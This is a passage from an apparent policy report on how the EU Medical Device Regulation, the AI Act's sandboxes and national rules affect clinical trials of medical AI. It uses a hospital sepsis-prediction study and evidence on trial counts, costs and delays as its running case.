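A regulatory sandbox is a controlled setting where a developer tests a new product under a plan agreed with an authority. The AI Act requires every member state to have at least one for AI, either its own or one shared with other states, and the Omnibus moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. The sepsis study ends five days before that deadline, so the hospital can't count on a place in a sandbox.

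A developer in an AI sandbox gets advice from the authority and a final report that notified bodies must take positively into account. If the developer follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority can't fine it for breaking the AI Act. The developer also can't be fined under other laws, such as the MDR, if the authority responsible for that law helped supervise the test and gave guidance on compliance.

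Developers who are protected from fines still have the same duties. Osborne Clarke's consolidated text shows that they remain liable for harm to others and that authorities can suspend a test. If the hospital tested its tool on patients in an AI sandbox, it would still need their consent, an ethics review and everything else the MDR requires for a clinical investigation.

Article 59 does loosen one rule. In a sandbox, a developer may reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose to develop, for example, AI that detects disease. The developer must show that anonymous or artificial data would not be enough, and the processing must not lead to decisions that affect the people whose data is used. The sepsis team could use this rule to train its model on old records, but not to show nurses warnings about current patients.

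The 2025 proposal would add separate sandboxes to the MDR. New Articles 59b and 59c would allow member states and the European Commission to set them up for emerging technologies. In its summary, the Commission mentions no exemption from consent, ethics review or compensation for injured participants, and it states that the proposal maintains people's right to physical and mental integrity. The new articles would also come after the MDR's exceptions to the approval procedure, not among its rules on clinical investigations. This suggests that the sandboxes are mainly meant to help products reach patients more easily, not to weaken protections for study participants.

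The protections in Articles 62 to 68 of the MDR apply to people in a clinical investigation. If a sandbox let a hospital use an uncertified tool in ordinary care, the hospital might argue that its patients were not study participants and so did not need to give signed consent. That argument would be weak if the hospital was systematically measuring the tool's safety or performance, because that meets the MDR's definition of a clinical investigation. The final text could prevent this dispute by stating that the protections apply to every patient on whom a developer tests a device in a sandbox.

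## How much the rules hold back clinical testing

The sepsis team faces months of paperwork before it can enrol its first patient, and it must then collect thousands of signatures. It is harder to tell whether burdens like these prevent trials of medical AI. Authorities usually count investigations of all devices together, so their figures don't show how many involve software. No count includes studies that teams abandon before applying.

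### Whether there are fewer trials

Eighteen national authorities answered questions about clinical investigations for the European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025). They reported that the number of applications had stayed steady over the years, that they had consistently granted about 85% of them, and that there were more investigations for research purposes.

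These answers are evidence against a collapse in testing, but a steady number of investigations isn't entirely good news, because one might have expected it to rise. European device sales grew by about 6% a year over the past decade, and the MDR requires more clinical evidence than the old directives did. The pandemic also disrupted investigations just before and after the MDR took effect, which makes the two periods harder to compare.

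Austria publishes yearly counts by type of sponsor. The table uses figures from BASG's *Klinische Prüfungen mit Medizinprodukten und Leistungsprüfungen von In-Vitro-Diagnostika* (2024) and leaves out 2021, when the law changed partway through the year:

| Studies submitted in Austria | Yearly average, 2015–2020 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices, academic sponsor | 36 | 22 | 22 |
| Devices, commercial sponsor | 40 | 35 | 32 |
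| Laboratory tests, commercial sponsor | 6 | 20 | 18 |

Academic device investigations fell by 38% and commercial ones by 17%. The number of academic investigations had ranged from 15 to 50 before the MDR, so 22 is low but within that range. BASG (2020) left out investigations that sponsors did not have to report at the time, so the figures for the two periods may not cover quite the same kinds of studies.

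BASG attributes the academic decline to stricter application requirements and to academic sponsors now having to pay the same fees as companies. The stricter requirements come from the EU regulations, but the equal fees are largely Austria's choice, since the Netherlands charges commercial sponsors three times as much as hospitals.

Commercial studies of laboratory tests roughly tripled over the same period. The agency attributes this to the new diagnostics regulation, which requires makers to supply more performance data. Strict evidence rules can therefore lead companies to run more studies, because they need the data to sell their products, while discouraging academics, who may not have a product.

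The Austrian figures moderately support the claim that academics ran fewer device investigations after the MDR, but they come from one small country and are not specific to AI.

### What developers report

Developers report far more harm than the trial counts suggest. In the European Commission's public consultation, only 3 of 240 respondents agreed that the MDR supported innovation. In a separate call for evidence, 243 of the 360 responses on innovation said that the MDR and the diagnostics regulation hindered it, and 112 described a disproportionate effect on small companies and start-ups. In one manufacturers' association's survey of its own industry, 54.4% of small and medium-sized companies and 47.6% of large ones reported a fall in the development of new devices.

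The Commission acknowledges that people with a negative view may have been more likely to respond to its consultation. Nearly half of the 243 critical responses came from companies and business associations, and only 15 came from academic or research institutions. The questions were also about innovation in general, and a company can find the MDR expensive without having abandoned a trial because of it.

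By contrast, the number of patents granted in the device sector rose by 29.5% between 2017 and 2024, so invention has continued. But a patent doesn't show that anyone tested the invention on patients. The surveys are good evidence that developers find the rules burdensome, but weak evidence of how many trials Europe has lost.

### Whether trials start later

Delay is easier to show, because the law sets the waiting times. In the German calendar in section 6, the sepsis study receives authorisation 86 days after the hospital first applies, even if nobody asks a question. A Dutch committee can take up to 112 days after validation.

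The MDR's own deadlines account for little of this waiting time. Under them, a class IIb software study could start soon after validation. Germany added a requirement for full authorisation, and both countries set their own time limits for ethics review.

Even for class III devices, the MDR's deadlines are not longer than those of the 1993 directive. Under the directive, a sponsor could start 60 days after notifying the authority, unless the authority objected. The MDR allows 10 days for validation and 45 for a decision. One advantage of the directive for sponsors was that they could treat silence as permission. Much software has also moved to a higher class, so some teams now face a procedure that their tools would not have needed before.

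A team can lose more time before it applies. If national authorities are unsure whether a product is a medical device, they can consult one another through an informal exchange called the Helsinki procedure. The procedure takes 347 days on average, according to the European Commission, and few research grants allow for a delay that long.

### Whether trials move to the United States or China

Stakeholders told the European Commission that companies increasingly launch new devices outside Europe first, particularly in the United States, where they find the regulatory process faster, cheaper and more predictable. This is only indirect evidence about where companies run trials, since it concerns where they sell.

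Published trials give a more direct comparison. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 trials published between January 2018 and November 2023. The United States and China ran the most.

The MDR can't explain much of that lead. More than half of the period came before May 2021, and many trials published in 2022 or 2023 must have started earlier. The United States and China also have large hospital systems and AI industries. To show that the MDR drove trials away, researchers would need to compare how the number of new trials changed in each region after 2021, ideally for similar products.

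The Swedish MASAI trial shows that European hospitals can run very large AI trials, but it is weaker evidence that the current rules permit them. It began about six weeks before the MDR applied and used a form of consent that the regulation might not allow today.

### What a study costs

The European Commission's *Cost-savings* (2025), a staff paper that accompanied the proposal to amend the MDR, estimates what makers spend on the clinical evidence for one device:

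| Device | Cost of clinical evidence | Assumed number per year |
|---|---|---|
| New, class III or implantable | €1.5 million | 390 |
| New, class IIa or IIb, not implantable | €500,000 | 360 |
| Modified, class III or implantable | €250,000 | 2,210 |
| Modified, class IIa or IIb, not implantable | €125,000 | 2,040 |

If the sepsis tool is class IIb, it belongs in the second row. But the figures cover every kind of device, and the Commission has no separate estimate for software. It took the costs, and the total of 5,000 sets of evidence a year, from stakeholders and experts, then divided that total among the classes using the mix of devices in an Italian national database. A set of evidence may include literature reviews and laboratory tests as well as a trial.

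These estimates are therefore rough. The Commission's own evaluation, published the same day, has no cost figures for clinical investigations because none could be obtained.

The staff paper also gives €500,000 as the cost of a single clinical investigation of a "class IIa device", but the calculation applies only to class IIa implants, such as dental screws. The Commission multiplied an estimated 50 patients by an estimated €10,000 per patient. National authorities counted 1,032 investigations across all device classes in 2024, and the Commission assumed that about 41 of them tested class IIa implants.

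The cost per patient doesn't apply to ward software. Section 6 estimated that a study randomising eight wards would need about 8,500 signed consent forms. At €10,000 per patient, the study would cost about €85 million, which is implausible for a tool that adds a warning to a screen. The costs of an implant study include procedures and follow-up visits for each patient, whereas most of the sepsis team's costs would be for preparing the software, monitoring the study and paying staff.

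Obtaining consent would be one of the larger costs. At 20 minutes each, 8,500 consent interviews would take about 2,800 hours. If an hour of staff time costs €50, the interviews would cost about €140,000, roughly 14 times the highest fee that Germany's BfArM charges for an application.

The European Commission estimates that applying to run certain studies of laboratory tests in four or five member states takes about €16,000 in administrative work for the sponsor and €11,000 in fees. A device investigation needs a longer file, so applying for one probably costs more. Application fees alone are unlikely to stop a well-funded trial, but they may well stop a doctoral student's pilot study.

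The cost of certification can discourage a hospital team from starting a trial, because a team that can't see how it would pay for certification has little reason to run a study designed to support it. In the European Commission's survey, 25 manufacturers reported an average cost of €641,878 for their first quality system certificate under the MDR, including staff time and documentation. The notified bodies' fees averaged only €43,417. These figures cover all kinds of device, and some certificates cover many products.

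### Which burdens come from the MDR itself

Critics often blame the MDR for obstacles that have at least four sources: the regulation itself, national rules, data protection law, and a shortage of money and staff.

The MDR itself requires signed consent from each participant, software that meets most safety requirements before the first patient joins, and a wait, normally of at least 38 days, before a substantial change to the study takes effect. Every member state has to apply these rules. They most restrict study designs that suit AI, such as comparing whole wards or improving a model during the study. For those designs, the MDR's text alone is good evidence that it constrains research.

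The regulation has also reduced some reporting work. Austrian sponsors reported 3,959 serious adverse events in 2020 and 524 in 2023. BASG attributes the drop to the MDR and the diagnostics regulation, under which sponsors report an event only if it has a causal link to the product or involves a fault in it. Most of the earlier reports concerned patients' underlying illnesses, and the agency welcomes the change because real warning signs are now easier to spot.

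**National rules** account for much of the variation between countries. The European Commission describes study authorisation as fragmented, with different procedures, timelines and fees that lead sponsors to submit the same material repeatedly, even for low-risk studies. Authorities also report spending between 37 and 156 staff hours per application.

Doctors' organisations also see a gap at EU level. The BioMed Alliance's *Review of the EU medical device regulations* (2025) criticises the lack of central capacity to manage the system, and the Alliance later called central coordination the most pressing need. The MDR's single application for studies in several countries was meant to provide some of this coordination, but the database module it depends on is still missing, which is a failure to implement the law rather than a flaw in the rule.

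Member states can remove some obstacles without waiting for the EU. In its list of demands, *Medizinforschungsgesetz*, the German medical technology association BVMed asked for specialised ethics committees, binding standard contracts and radiation protection deadlines that match those for device studies. German law now provides for standard contract clauses (BVMed 2025, training slides).

The MDR doesn't govern trials of medicines, but BASG (2026) reports that in Austria, extra national requirements and fees continue to reduce applications for these trials too, from both academic and commercial sponsors. This suggests that replacing the MDR would not solve the whole problem, although the comparison is imperfect because medicines have a demanding EU law of their own.

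The effect of **data protection** rules is harder to assess. BVMed wants the rules interpreted clearly and uniformly, and companies and researchers have asked the Commission to align device law better with the GDPR. A hospital that has to consult the data protection authority can lose up to 14 weeks. But the GDPR has applied since May 2018, so it probably doesn't explain a decline that began after 2021. It also covers tests on stored records, so it gives teams no obvious reason to prefer those tests to live trials.

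**Money and staff** determine who can cope with the other three obstacles. In the European Commission's survey of 254 companies and other economic operators, small and medium-sized firms employed an average of 20 full-time staff on device regulation, and large firms employed 167. A university research group may have none. Of 47 notified bodies, 25 said that more than three-quarters of the clinical or performance evaluation reports they received were incomplete or inaccurate. These figures don't show how much of the problem comes from inexperience and how much from unclear requirements.

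National rules cause most of the delay in the sepsis study, although most of the work comes from the MDR. The hospital's ability to do that work depends on funding.

### Why the constraint may be worth its cost

A sepsis model adopted by hundreds of hospitals in the United States shows what these rules are meant to prevent. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic patient records, developed the model. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

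The researchers measured how well Epic's model separated patients with sepsis from other patients, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At the warning threshold they tested, the model would have flagged 18% of all hospital stays and missed 67% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

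Google's software for detecting diabetic eye disease matched specialists during development. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) studied its use in 11 clinics in Thailand. Nurses submitted 1,838 images, and the software rejected 21% of them as too low in quality, often because the nurses had taken them in poorly lit rooms. Patients whose images it rejected could be sent to a specialist, which for some meant a long journey.

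Both cases support testing medical AI where staff will use it, but with conditions. If the sepsis tool's results were as poor as those from Michigan, a ward that had cut its nurses' rounds could miss two-thirds of its sepsis cases. A study plan that keeps the rounds, freezes the model and sets a limit on missed cases would expose the problem with much less harm.

Lawmakers also had earlier scandals in mind when they wrote the MDR. One French company had filled breast implants with industrial silicone, and some metal hip joints and surgical meshes had injured patients. The European Commission says these cases pointed to weaknesses including insufficient clinical data for some devices. It has seen no major safety crisis since the new regulations took effect, but many devices on sale still rest on approvals under the old directives, so that can't be credited entirely to the MDR.

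The regulation was supposed to make clinical evidence more transparent, but it has barely done so. Companies surveyed for the evaluation had produced more than 2,800 reports and summaries of clinical investigations but had published only 957. The BioMed Alliance also says that clinical evidence is not transparent enough. Of the 86 randomised AI trials that Han and colleagues reviewed, 70 reported a positive main result, and some failures have probably gone unpublished. If they stay unpublished, other hospitals may repeat the same mistakes.

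The two failures also give critics an argument. Wong and colleagues exposed the weak sepsis model without a trial, by analysing hospital data retrospectively. Under the MDR, a comparable study of stored records would usually need no application. The MDR makes evaluation both compulsory and expensive, and these are separate effects.

The rules can discourage hospitals from studying the tools they use. As section 6 explained, a hospital can use a CE-marked sepsis tool on every patient without a study, but it needs their signed consent to study how well the tool works. Doctors can also use a general chatbot that nobody has tested on patients.

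Companies have their own reason to avoid live trials, because testing on stored records is cheaper and can be enough to get a certificate for devices below class III. The two surveys of published radiology AI studies in section 8 fit this pattern, since the share of prospective studies did not rise between them. But stored records would be cheaper under any law, and many of those studies predate the MDR. It is even harder to measure how often hospitals use software without testing it, because a hospital that never sets up a study leaves no record of that decision.

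These incentives exist, but the evidence doesn't show how often hospitals or companies act on them. They justify lighter rules for hospitals that check CE-marked tools within their intended purpose, but are a weaker argument for relaxing the conditions on a new tool such as the sepsis team's, whose faults in ward use are still unknown.

### What the 2025 proposal would leave in place

The European Commission's staff paper describes two changes to study procedures. Sponsors would no longer have to seek authorisation for, or give notice of, certain low-risk studies of laboratory tests, such as those that use routine blood draws or leftover samples. Sponsors that test a device or laboratory test as part of a drug trial could choose a joint assessment. Neither change would apply to a study of the sepsis tool alone. The paper includes no savings from simpler consent, cheaper applications or a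 shorter wait for changes to a device under study.

The larger savings come from helping makers avoid new studies. The Commission expects makers to save about €245 million a year by relying more on similar devices, existing data and computer models. About two-thirds of that would come from changes to existing devices. New class IIa and IIb devices that are not implants, the group that includes most new medical AI, account for only €18 million, or 7%. The Commission got that figure by assuming that a fifth of their makers would use the alternatives and halve their costs.

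Dropping the compulsory investigation for class IIa implants would save another €20.6 million but would not affect software. The new Rule 11 would not reduce the burden much either, since almost all medical software would stay in class IIa or above, according to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*. The proposed pre-agreed plans for changes apply to changes that need a notified body's approval, so they would not let the sepsis team retrain its model halfway through a trial.

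Two other parts of the proposal could help investigators indirectly. Developers could get joint advice from scientific and regulatory experts before committing to a study design, which might keep them from collecting the wrong data. Closer coordination between national authorities, with help from the European Medicines Agency, could also reduce wasted effort. But investigators would still have to prepare the same file, and unless Parliament or the Council adds a simpler form of consent, they will still need a signature from every patient in a study that compares whole wards.
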